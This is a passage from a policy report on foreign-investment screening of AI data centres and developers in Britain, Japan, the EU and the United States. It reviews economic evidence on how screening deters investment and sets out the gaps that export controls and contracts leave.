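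Britain's revised screening rules will probably cover developers of general-purpose AI models more clearly than the current ones do. The current rules cover AI for three purposes only: identifying or tracking people, objects and events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. The 2025 consultation draft dropped some users of off-the-shelf tools but added companies that create or improve AI capabilities. The final version will be narrower than that draft. According to a footnote in the government's response, the "changes" it describes are to the draft, not to the law in force.

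The government estimates that the combined effect could range from about 35 more filings a year to about 10 fewer (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Some respondents thought it had underestimated the number of new data-centre filings. The government kept its estimate and said that the available data made an accurate prediction difficult.

These changes are not yet law. The government said in March that it would lay the regulations before Parliament later in 2026, but it appears not to have done so by early December. Gowling WLG's *UK National Security and Investment Act reforms* (2026) confirms that the existing rules apply until then. An investor that signs a data-centre deal this winter should check when the new rules start, because the Gulf fund's 30% stake would need approval if the deal closed after that date.

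Britain has also declined to create a fast track for investors from allied countries like the one the US Treasury is building. Such a scheme would not fit easily into an Act whose filing duties apply regardless of nationality. An investor from a friendly country can also buy a company whose other shareholders, suppliers or customers are the concern. A fast track might save less time in Britain. In the foreword to the March document, Darren Jones, the minister who decides these cases, says that most deals clear within 30 working days. The case for a fast track is that, without one, a fund with a long clean record still has to file every time. American investors get no special treatment in Britain, even though CFIUS exempts qualifying British investors from some of its reviews.

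### Japan: an old law with a new committee

Japan screens investment under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act (FEFTA), which sets much lower thresholds than the British or Dutch rules. In designated sectors, which include information processing and software, a foreign investor must normally file before it buys 1% of a listed company or a single share of an unlisted one. A computing business usually falls in such a sector, so the Gulf fund would probably have to file for its 30% of the data centre.

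Many passive investors are exempt from filing in advance if they promise not to take a board seat, propose the sale of a sensitive business or seek access to secret technology. This resembles the American distinction between passive and active stakes, although the list of rights is slightly different. State-owned investors generally can't use the exemption unless the finance ministry has accredited them, and the exemption is narrower in the strictest sectors. The Gulf fund's board seat would disqualify it anyway.

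On 29 May 2026 Japan's parliament passed the amendments that the press calls the "Japanese CFIUS". According to Jiji Press' *Japan OKs Bill to Establish Japan’s Version of CFIUS* (2026), they are meant to prevent leaks of technology and information critical to national security. The government promulgated them on 5 June. Some provisions, including a new procedure for consultation between ministries, took effect immediately. The rest must take effect before 5 June 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New FDI Regulations in Japan and Interagency Oversight Akin to US CFIUS* (2026).

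According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Japan Expands Investment Screening Regime, Forms CFIUS-Like Investment Screening Panel* (2026), the government formed the Japan Foreign Investment Commission, a body drawn from several ministries, on 29 June. Kang and Belosludova (2026), in *Japan Passes FEFTA Amendments Expanding FDI Screening*, note that the amendments add a framework for consultation to the existing law and do not create a separate central authority like CFIUS in the United States. The finance minister and the minister responsible for the industry still formally make the decisions. In practice, more ministries will see an AI investor's data-centre deal, and a defence or intelligence concern is less likely to go unnoticed.

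The most important substantive change concerns purchases outside Japan. Baker McKenzie's *Major amendments to FEFTA's FDI provisions promulgated* (2026) reports that screening will extend to certain indirect acquisitions, including the purchase of 50% or more of the votes in a foreign company that holds interests in a Japanese one. Suppose the Gulf fund buys 60% of an American data-centre operator that owns a campus near Tokyo. Once the rule takes effect, the fund may have to file in Japan as well as with CFIUS. A 40% purchase would fall below that threshold. Global operators own sites in many countries, so the rule could add a Japanese review to deals that neither the buyer nor the seller thinks of as Japanese.

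The amendments also set out a procedure for agreeing conditions with an investor, which officials have so far handled informally. Written rules should help investors know what officials can ask for and when.

The third change will let officials demand a detailed report from an investor that did not need to file in advance, and then recommend or order it to sell, if a security concern emerges later. A foreign fund with a passive stake in a Japanese model developer could face such an order if the developer's models turned out to have military uses unforeseen when the fund invested. The power makes light initial screening less risky for the government but leaves the investor less certain it can keep its stake.

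Japan's rules for new projects are also stricter than the EU minimum. Opening a branch or factory counts as an inward investment under FEFTA, as does taking shares in a newly formed Japanese company. A foreign company that wants to build and run a data centre may therefore have to file before it starts if its business is in a designated sector.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the EU's future minimum and the rules now in force in four countries. The German and Dutch rows cover data centres only.

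| Rules | What triggers a filing | Thresholds | New (greenfield) projects | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU minimum, from 17 January 2028 | A foreign investor, or an EU company it controls, takes an active stake in a listed sector | No minimum stake; the state decides which data centres are critical | No filing required; states may choose to screen | 45 days, then an investigation with no EU limit |
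| Germany | An investor from outside the EU buys into critical infrastructure | 10% of votes; 3.5 MW for a data centre that rents out space | Not covered | Two months, then usually four more |
| Netherlands | An investor gains predominant control of a data-centre operator | 30% of votes; over 50 MW, with exceptions | No filing for the building, but the minister can prohibit holding control as well as acquiring it | Eight weeks, plus up to six months |
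| United Kingdom | Any buyer, British or foreign, buys into one of 17 areas | Over 25% of shares or votes; all third-party data centres once the new regulations apply | No filing, but purchases of land and other assets can be called in | 30 working days, then 30 more, which the government can extend by 45 |
| Japan | A foreign investor buys into a designated sector | 1% of a listed company or one share of an unlisted one; indirect purchases of 50% by June 2027 | Covered in designated sectors | 30 days, which officials can shorten or extend to five months |

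## Whether screening deters capital and whether it catches the risk

Governments adopted these rules believing that harmless investors would keep investing and that reviewers would stop the dangerous ones. Economists have tested the first belief on tens of thousands of deals. The second is harder to test, because governments keep most of their reasons for decisions secret and nobody can observe the harm a refused investor would have done.

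### How much investment screening costs

The closest American evidence concerns start-ups. After Congress extended CFIUS's powers to small stakes in 2018, the parties at first had to file only in 27 listed industries, such as biotechnology and semiconductor manufacturing. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) reports Fiona Paine's comparison of start-up funding in affected industries and in others, before and after the change. Chinese venture capital firms backed about 39% fewer start-ups in the affected industries, relative to the others, and the number of start-ups that raised venture money from anyone fell by 10%.

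Chinese investors had joined only about a tenth of funding rounds in those industries, so the deals they gave up explain roughly four points of the ten-point decline. American investors probably account for much of the rest. Those that used to invest alongside Chinese firms cut their investment in US start-ups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. They had lost partners who could help start-ups enter the Chinese market. Biotech start-ups with a Chinese investor were 22% more likely to register drug trials in China.

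Paine's estimate may partly reflect other American measures against technology transfer to China, which arrived in the same years and may have hit the same industries. Chinese firms may also have moved their money into unaffected industries, which would make the gap between affected and unaffected industries larger than the loss of investment. That would fit the view of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2022) that Chinese investment in America had not fallen overall.

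European countries began screening different sectors at different times. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) used these differences to compare screened sectors with unscreened ones, and countries that screened a sector with countries that didn't. Cross-border venture deals fell by about 21% after screening began. Rounds from Series A onwards, which the paper classes as late-stage, fell by 37%, while the earliest rounds showed no clear change. Deals with an investor from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by almost 60%.

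The authors conclude that without screening, Europe would have had about 2,000 more deals in the screened sectors between 2007 and 2022, on top of the actual 7,200. That figure is less certain than the percentages, because they estimated the effect using only deals from before the pandemic, and the number of screened sectors quadrupled after it began.

*Mild Deglobalization* (Eichenauer and Wang, 2024) applies a similar method to mergers and acquisitions in 43 countries from 2007 to 2022. The number of cross-border deals in a newly screened sector fell by 11.7-16.0%, or 20 to 27 deals per country. Purchases of minority stakes fell, but purchases of half a company or more increased. Deals between members of the EU and its close partners mostly escape screening and did not fall, which suggests that screening caused the drop elsewhere.

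The effect on acquisitions disappeared after two years, but the lost deals did not come back. The estimate may overstate the worldwide loss. If an investor gives up a German company and buys a similar one in a country that doesn't screen, the screened group loses a deal and the comparison group gains one.

Most other researchers also find a fall. Godsell, Lel and Miller (2018), in *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization*, found fewer foreign takeovers in security-related American industries after Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007, mainly among companies that do a lot of research. But experts disagree about what a study of 17 OECD countries by Albori and colleagues shows. Eichenauer and Wang cite it as finding that screening has no effect on investment, while the later European venture-capital paper cites it as evidence that stricter rules reduce investment. Both may be right if outright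 restrictions deter investors more than reviews do.

### Which investors stay away

Governments intend screening to deter investors from rival states without deterring those from allies. *Selective Scrutiny*, a study of technology takeovers from 2013 to 2023, reports this pattern in the United States, where Chinese companies sharply reduced their purchases after 2018 while buyers from allied countries maintained or increased theirs. Such a comparison can't easily separate the effect of the American law from that of Beijing's own limits on money leaving China.

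In Europe the effect looks much less selective than in the United States. In Maastricht University's *Screening or deterring investments into the European Union?*, the economist Mau also finds that acquisitions fell more in countries that adopted screening, but he could not attribute the fall to Chinese or state-controlled buyers. Eichenauer and Wang found that deals by American companies fell too. The difference is plausible because CFIUS has long been hardest on Chinese buyers, whereas many European laws apply to every investor from outside the EU.

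### What this means for AI

None of these studies measures investment in data centres or frontier developers. Eichenauer and Wang leave out greenfield projects, and the venture studies cover companies that raise a few million dollars at a time. In Europe's screened sectors the average venture deal became larger, probably because legal costs that are trivial in a $500 million round can prevent a $2 million one. If so, screening should deter few of the very large AI investments.

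The late-stage result is more worrying for European developers. Few European funds can lead a large round, so companies there turn to American, Asian and Gulf investors when they need the most money. The EU's new rules will cover investors from all three regions.

Foreign investment has continued in the meantime. Foreign investors announced more than $270 billion of data-centre projects in 2025, a year when global foreign investment grew by only 6%, according to UNCTAD (2026), the UN's trade and development body. UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026) shows that strategic sectors, which include AI infrastructure and chips, rose from 16% of greenfield investment in 2020 to 44% in 2025. These figures are weak evidence that screening does not deter investment, because most screening laws exempt greenfield projects. Some investors may have built new sites to avoid a review, and some announced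 projects will never open.

Filings are more direct evidence of whether screening deters capital. Covington reports that investors from France, Germany, Singapore and South Korea filed 24 more declarations with CFIUS in 2025 than in 2024, so they were evidently still willing to go through a review.

### Refusal, delay and uncertainty

Governments refuse very few deals. A&O Shearman's *Navigating in the dark* reports that 86% of EU decisions in 2024 were clearances without conditions. CFIUS's security concerns ended fewer than ten deals filed in 2025. A refusal can still affect companies that had no part in the deal. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* finds that after CFIUS denies a foreign takeover, foreign takeovers in the same industry fall, domestic buyers don't make up the difference, and share prices in the industry drop.

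An older study, Connell and Huang (2014), found the opposite reaction in share prices. After five American prohibitions, the blocked company's domestic competitors gained about 2%. The two results are compatible in principle, because investors may be glad that a competitor has lost a rich foreign parent or may worry that their own company has become harder to sell. If CFIUS refused a Gulf fund's purchase of one data-centre operator, the owners of other operators would have reason to worry, because Gulf funds are among the few buyers that can pay tens of billions of dollars.

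Delay is a more common cost than refusal, but it barely appears in official figures. The lapses in American government funding stopped the clock in open cases and, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), also delayed the acceptance of new filings. Kirkland & Ellis wants CFIUS to publish the lapses' effect on clearance times. Delay can be expensive for a campus under construction. Suppose the campus company had drawn half of its $6 billion in loans, at 7% interest, when its review stalled. Interest would cost it $17.5 million a month, or $70 million over a four-month delay, compared with a filing fee of $300,000.

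Uncertainty affects even deals that no authority examines, because the parties must pay lawyers to find out whether they need to file and decide who bears the risk of a bad answer. Freshfields' *From screening to structuring* (2026) reports that screening now influences price, timing and the allocation of risk in sensitive deals. Vague rules add to the uncertainty. AVCJ's *China VC and US regulation* (2019) reported that ambiguity in the then-new American filing duty had led investors to cancel deals unnecessarily. Screening has also reached consumer products, as when Austria reviewed the Japanese purchase of a Viennese maker of children's electric toothbrushes.

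Eichenauer and her colleagues on both European papers infer by elimination that uncertainty and legal costs explain most of the missing deals, because governments prohibit only about 1%. Their data can't distinguish a harmless pension fund that gave up from a state-backed buyer that never applied because it expected a refusal. The law is supposed to deter the second investor, so part of the measured loss of investment is a benefit.

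### Whether investors carry technology home

Screening is useful only if foreign investors take something valuable. Akcigit and colleagues (2024), whose results Paine and colleagues summarise, provide the best evidence that they do. Their study covers investments by foreign corporations in American start-ups from 1976 to 2015. After an investment, patenting in the same field rose in the investor's home country, and the investing company became more likely to cite the start-up's patents. The effect was strongest where the investor's country lagged behind and where the technology had many uses. Chinese investments were followed by two to three times the average amount of this spillover.

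A Federal Reserve note (2024) on the same research lists board observers as one way corporate investors learn from the companies they back. Paine found related evidence in biotechnology. Before 2018, Chinese and American start-ups that shared a Chinese investor tended to make progress on similar therapies together. Afterwards the link weakened and the Chinese companies fell further behind.

Patents show only the knowledge that companies choose to publish, so the theft of model weights would not appear in them. The sample also consists of corporations that could use a start-up's technology in their own products. A sovereign wealth fund with no laboratory may pass on much less knowledge, unless its state also owns an AI company.

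### What investor review misses

The strongest argument against relying on investor review is that most ways to gain influence over AI don't require a reviewable investment. The largest gap is new construction, which receives most foreign data-centre money and which CFIUS can seldom examine. In 2025 the Trump administration promised to strengthen CFIUS's authority over new construction. But by August 2026, Covington notes, the administration's national security strategy for science and technology set out only an intention "to monitor" certain high-risk projects in consultation with Congress.

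Loans are another gap in screening. Kateeva, a Californian company, made printers for manufacturing display screens. It needed a lot of capital when American venture firms preferred software, so in 2016 it raised $88 million in a round led by Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL. In 2019 a Chinese finance group lent it more through convertible debt, which strengthened the Chinese investors' control. The founders and senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China.

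CFIUS can now review some convertible loans, but the lender's power over Kateeva came from the company's shortage of other backers. The case also supports the opposite argument, because Kateeva might have failed in 2016 without Chinese money.

Renting computing power escapes review too, because the customer buys no stake. Investors can also keep their stakes outside the rules. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, advises funds that buy into AI and data infrastructure to structure minority investments so that they trigger fewer reviews. Eichenauer and colleagues suspected that some European investors keep each stake just below the threshold, but could not check because their data rarely included the size of a stake. Paine and colleagues point to limited partners as another gap, because the American rules concentrate on fund managers.

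Some investors hide who they are. ITIF's *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) call this "false flagging" when Chinese buyers do it.

No legal definition covers the leverage an investor can have without any formal right, which is the soft power that worried Amodei in his 2025 message to Anthropic's staff. Neither party would report it in a filing, because the investor has asked for nothing.

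### Whether other tools cover the gaps

A common reply is that investor review is the wrong tool for these problems, and that export controls, physical and digital security, and well-drafted contracts deal with what an outsider can do, whoever owns the shares.

| Gap in investor review | Tool that might cover it | What the tool leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A new foreign-owned campus | Export controls on its chips | Customers can still rent those chips from abroad |
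| A loan to an AI company | A prior agreement on who runs the company after a default | The lender's influence before any default |
| A leased hall | The tenant's own locks, guards and encryption | The landlord still controls power and cooling |
| A small stake with no special rights | A contract that grants no seat or briefings | Informal contacts |
| Dependence on one backer | Other investors or a stock-market listing | Nothing helps if no other investor will pay |

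**Export controls** have the widest reach, because they apply to chips rather than shareholders. Paine and colleagues compare them with nuclear treaties, which restrict enrichment equipment but not knowledge of physics. Their record is mixed. After the United States restricted chip exports to China, companies in allied countries that had not adopted the restrictions sold China similar goods in record quantities. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used chips that fell just within the American performance limits, and also relied on stockpiling and smuggling. American suppliers that lost Chinese customers saw their profits, employment and market value fall.

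Export controls also do not address a shareholder's veto. When Commerce applied them to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had to switch the models off for American customers as well. A review of one investor would have affected far fewer people.

Site security is the best protection against theft. A separate network and a guarded door work equally well against an investor's engineer, a bribed employee and a burglar. But the owner of a site usually hires the guards and sets their budget, so a government that distrusts the owner needs its own inspectors or a tenant with enough bargaining power to insist on good security. CFIUS's agencies currently visit few sites.

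Contract terms depend on the company's motives and bargaining power. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for relying on such terms in a16z (2018): "Economic self-interest is actually the best deterrent against intellectual property leakage." This holds for trade secrets, since a company that lets its technology leak loses customers, but it fails when the company is short of money, as Kateeva was. Terms that protect a company from its investor also don't protect the public from a deal that suits both of them, and Paine and colleagues add that start-ups often don't count harm to national security as harm to themselves.

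The reply is therefore right about access, because export controls and security protect chips and weights better than a review of shareholders does, and they also cover tenants and employees. It is mostly wrong about control, because these measures can't stop a foreign state from acquiring the power to cancel a developer's contracts or dismiss its managers. No tool in the table removes leverage completely.

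### What each side wants

The administration holds that allied capital helps America stay ahead of China, and on that basis it promised the fast track in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Encourages Foreign Investment While Protecting National Security* (2025). Business groups share the aim. Global Business Alliance's *The Vital Review of Cross-Border Investments* argues for a CFIUS that focuses "narrowly — and strictly" on security threats and avoids economic isolationism. Heifetz and Grotto (2025), in *CFIUS and America First Investment*, call the committee "ripe for reform" seven years after its expansion.

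ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, wants more restrictions on Chinese investment. It asks Congress for a tougher version of the 2018 law that would protect industries important to economic competitiveness as well as those tied directly to security. Under such a law, a Chinese-backed buyer could lose a deal because of the deal's effect on American market share.

Some critics of Gulf money fear that it opens a route to China, as American officials did in G42's case. Others fear dependence, as Amodei did even while he sought the region's money. The administration's response is to ease restrictions on investors that can prove their distance from China. Its August strategy suggests that an ally's own limits on investment in China could count as proof, according to Covington.

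Another approach would base the rules on the access an investor gains, regardless of nationality. Freshfields' *Foreign Investment Monitor* (2026) comes close to this by describing the risk in data centres as a matter of data access, control and resilience, though it is reporting current practice rather than proposing a law. Britain's filing duty already applies to buyers of every nationality. Access-based rules would catch an American front company working for a foreign state and treat a harmless foreign pension fund with less suspicion.

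The main objection to ignoring nationality is that investments by Chinese corporate investors were followed by far more spillovers than those by other investors. But Akcigit and colleagues also found that the technological gap between the investor's country and the recipient's mattered. Nationality may partly stand in for that gap and for the investor's line of business. By the same logic, a company from a friendly state that is trying to catch up in AI deserves more scrutiny than the state's friendliness suggests.

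### Politics in the reviews

Some observers think politics now decides cases that should be decided on security grounds. MLex's *CFIUS politicization, state CFIUS copycats foreshadow 2026* argues that 2025 ended any illusion that the American review was free of politics. The U.S. Steel case is the clearest support, since two presidents reached opposite decisions on the same purchase by a company from an allied country.

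According to Covington, officials disagree about whether any foreign company should be allowed to buy the only qualified supplier to an important weapons programme. In the past, a promise to keep supplying the military usually settled the matter, but negotiations can now turn into a debate about whether the deal advances "America First" goals. A developer whose model the military could not easily replace might face the same debate if a Japanese or Emirati group tried to buy it.

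The administration has announced preliminary talks with China about a joint "Board of Investment", according to Dechert. The board has no defined powers and could not exempt anyone from CFIUS review, but it might identify kinds of investment that both governments consider safe.

Researchers suggest that investment screening has several motives besides security. Li argues in *Technology Diffusion and National Security-Based Restrictions on Inward FDI* that a government also uses reviews to gain control over domestic technology companies that ordinary regulation hardly reaches. Paine and colleagues warn that companies may seek protection from foreign competitors in the name of security, while large global companies lobby to stay outside the rules. Secrecy makes both practices hard to detect, so Mau wants governments to publish more about their decisions.

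There is little evidence that screening is systematically abused. *Welche Konsequenzen haben außenwirtschaftliche Investitionskontrollen?* (von Zedlitz, 2026), a German review of the research, found hardly any empirical work on protectionist motives in screening. Chinese buyers, mostly of technology companies, received 92% of CFIUS's denials. Either a security policy aimed at China or a politically popular campaign against it would produce that pattern, so the figure can't show which motive is behind the denials.

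### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is over four questions of fact. The first is whether other investors can replace foreign money. Paine's results suggest that they do not replace it for small start-ups. The evidence for the largest developers is mixed, since Anthropic listed successfully but OpenAI did not fill its funding round.

Defenders and critics of state funds also disagree about whether the funds pass on what they learn. The patent studies cover corporations, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for sovereign wealth funds, so both sides are reasoning by analogy.

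A third disagreement is about verification. A policy that rewards companies for distancing themselves from China works only if officials can check whether they have done so, and the public can't see what G42 or any other Gulf company has shown officials.

The value of screening also depends on how much harm a bad investment would do. Akcigit and colleagues built a model that weighs the money start-ups gain from foreign corporate investors against the knowledge those investors take. They based their high estimate of the security cost on past American spending on nuclear deterrence, and set it at 2.3% of GDP, or roughly $700 billion a year in today's American economy. At that cost, higher barriers to these investors could be worthwhile. With more modest costs, the best barriers in the model were lower than those the United States had.
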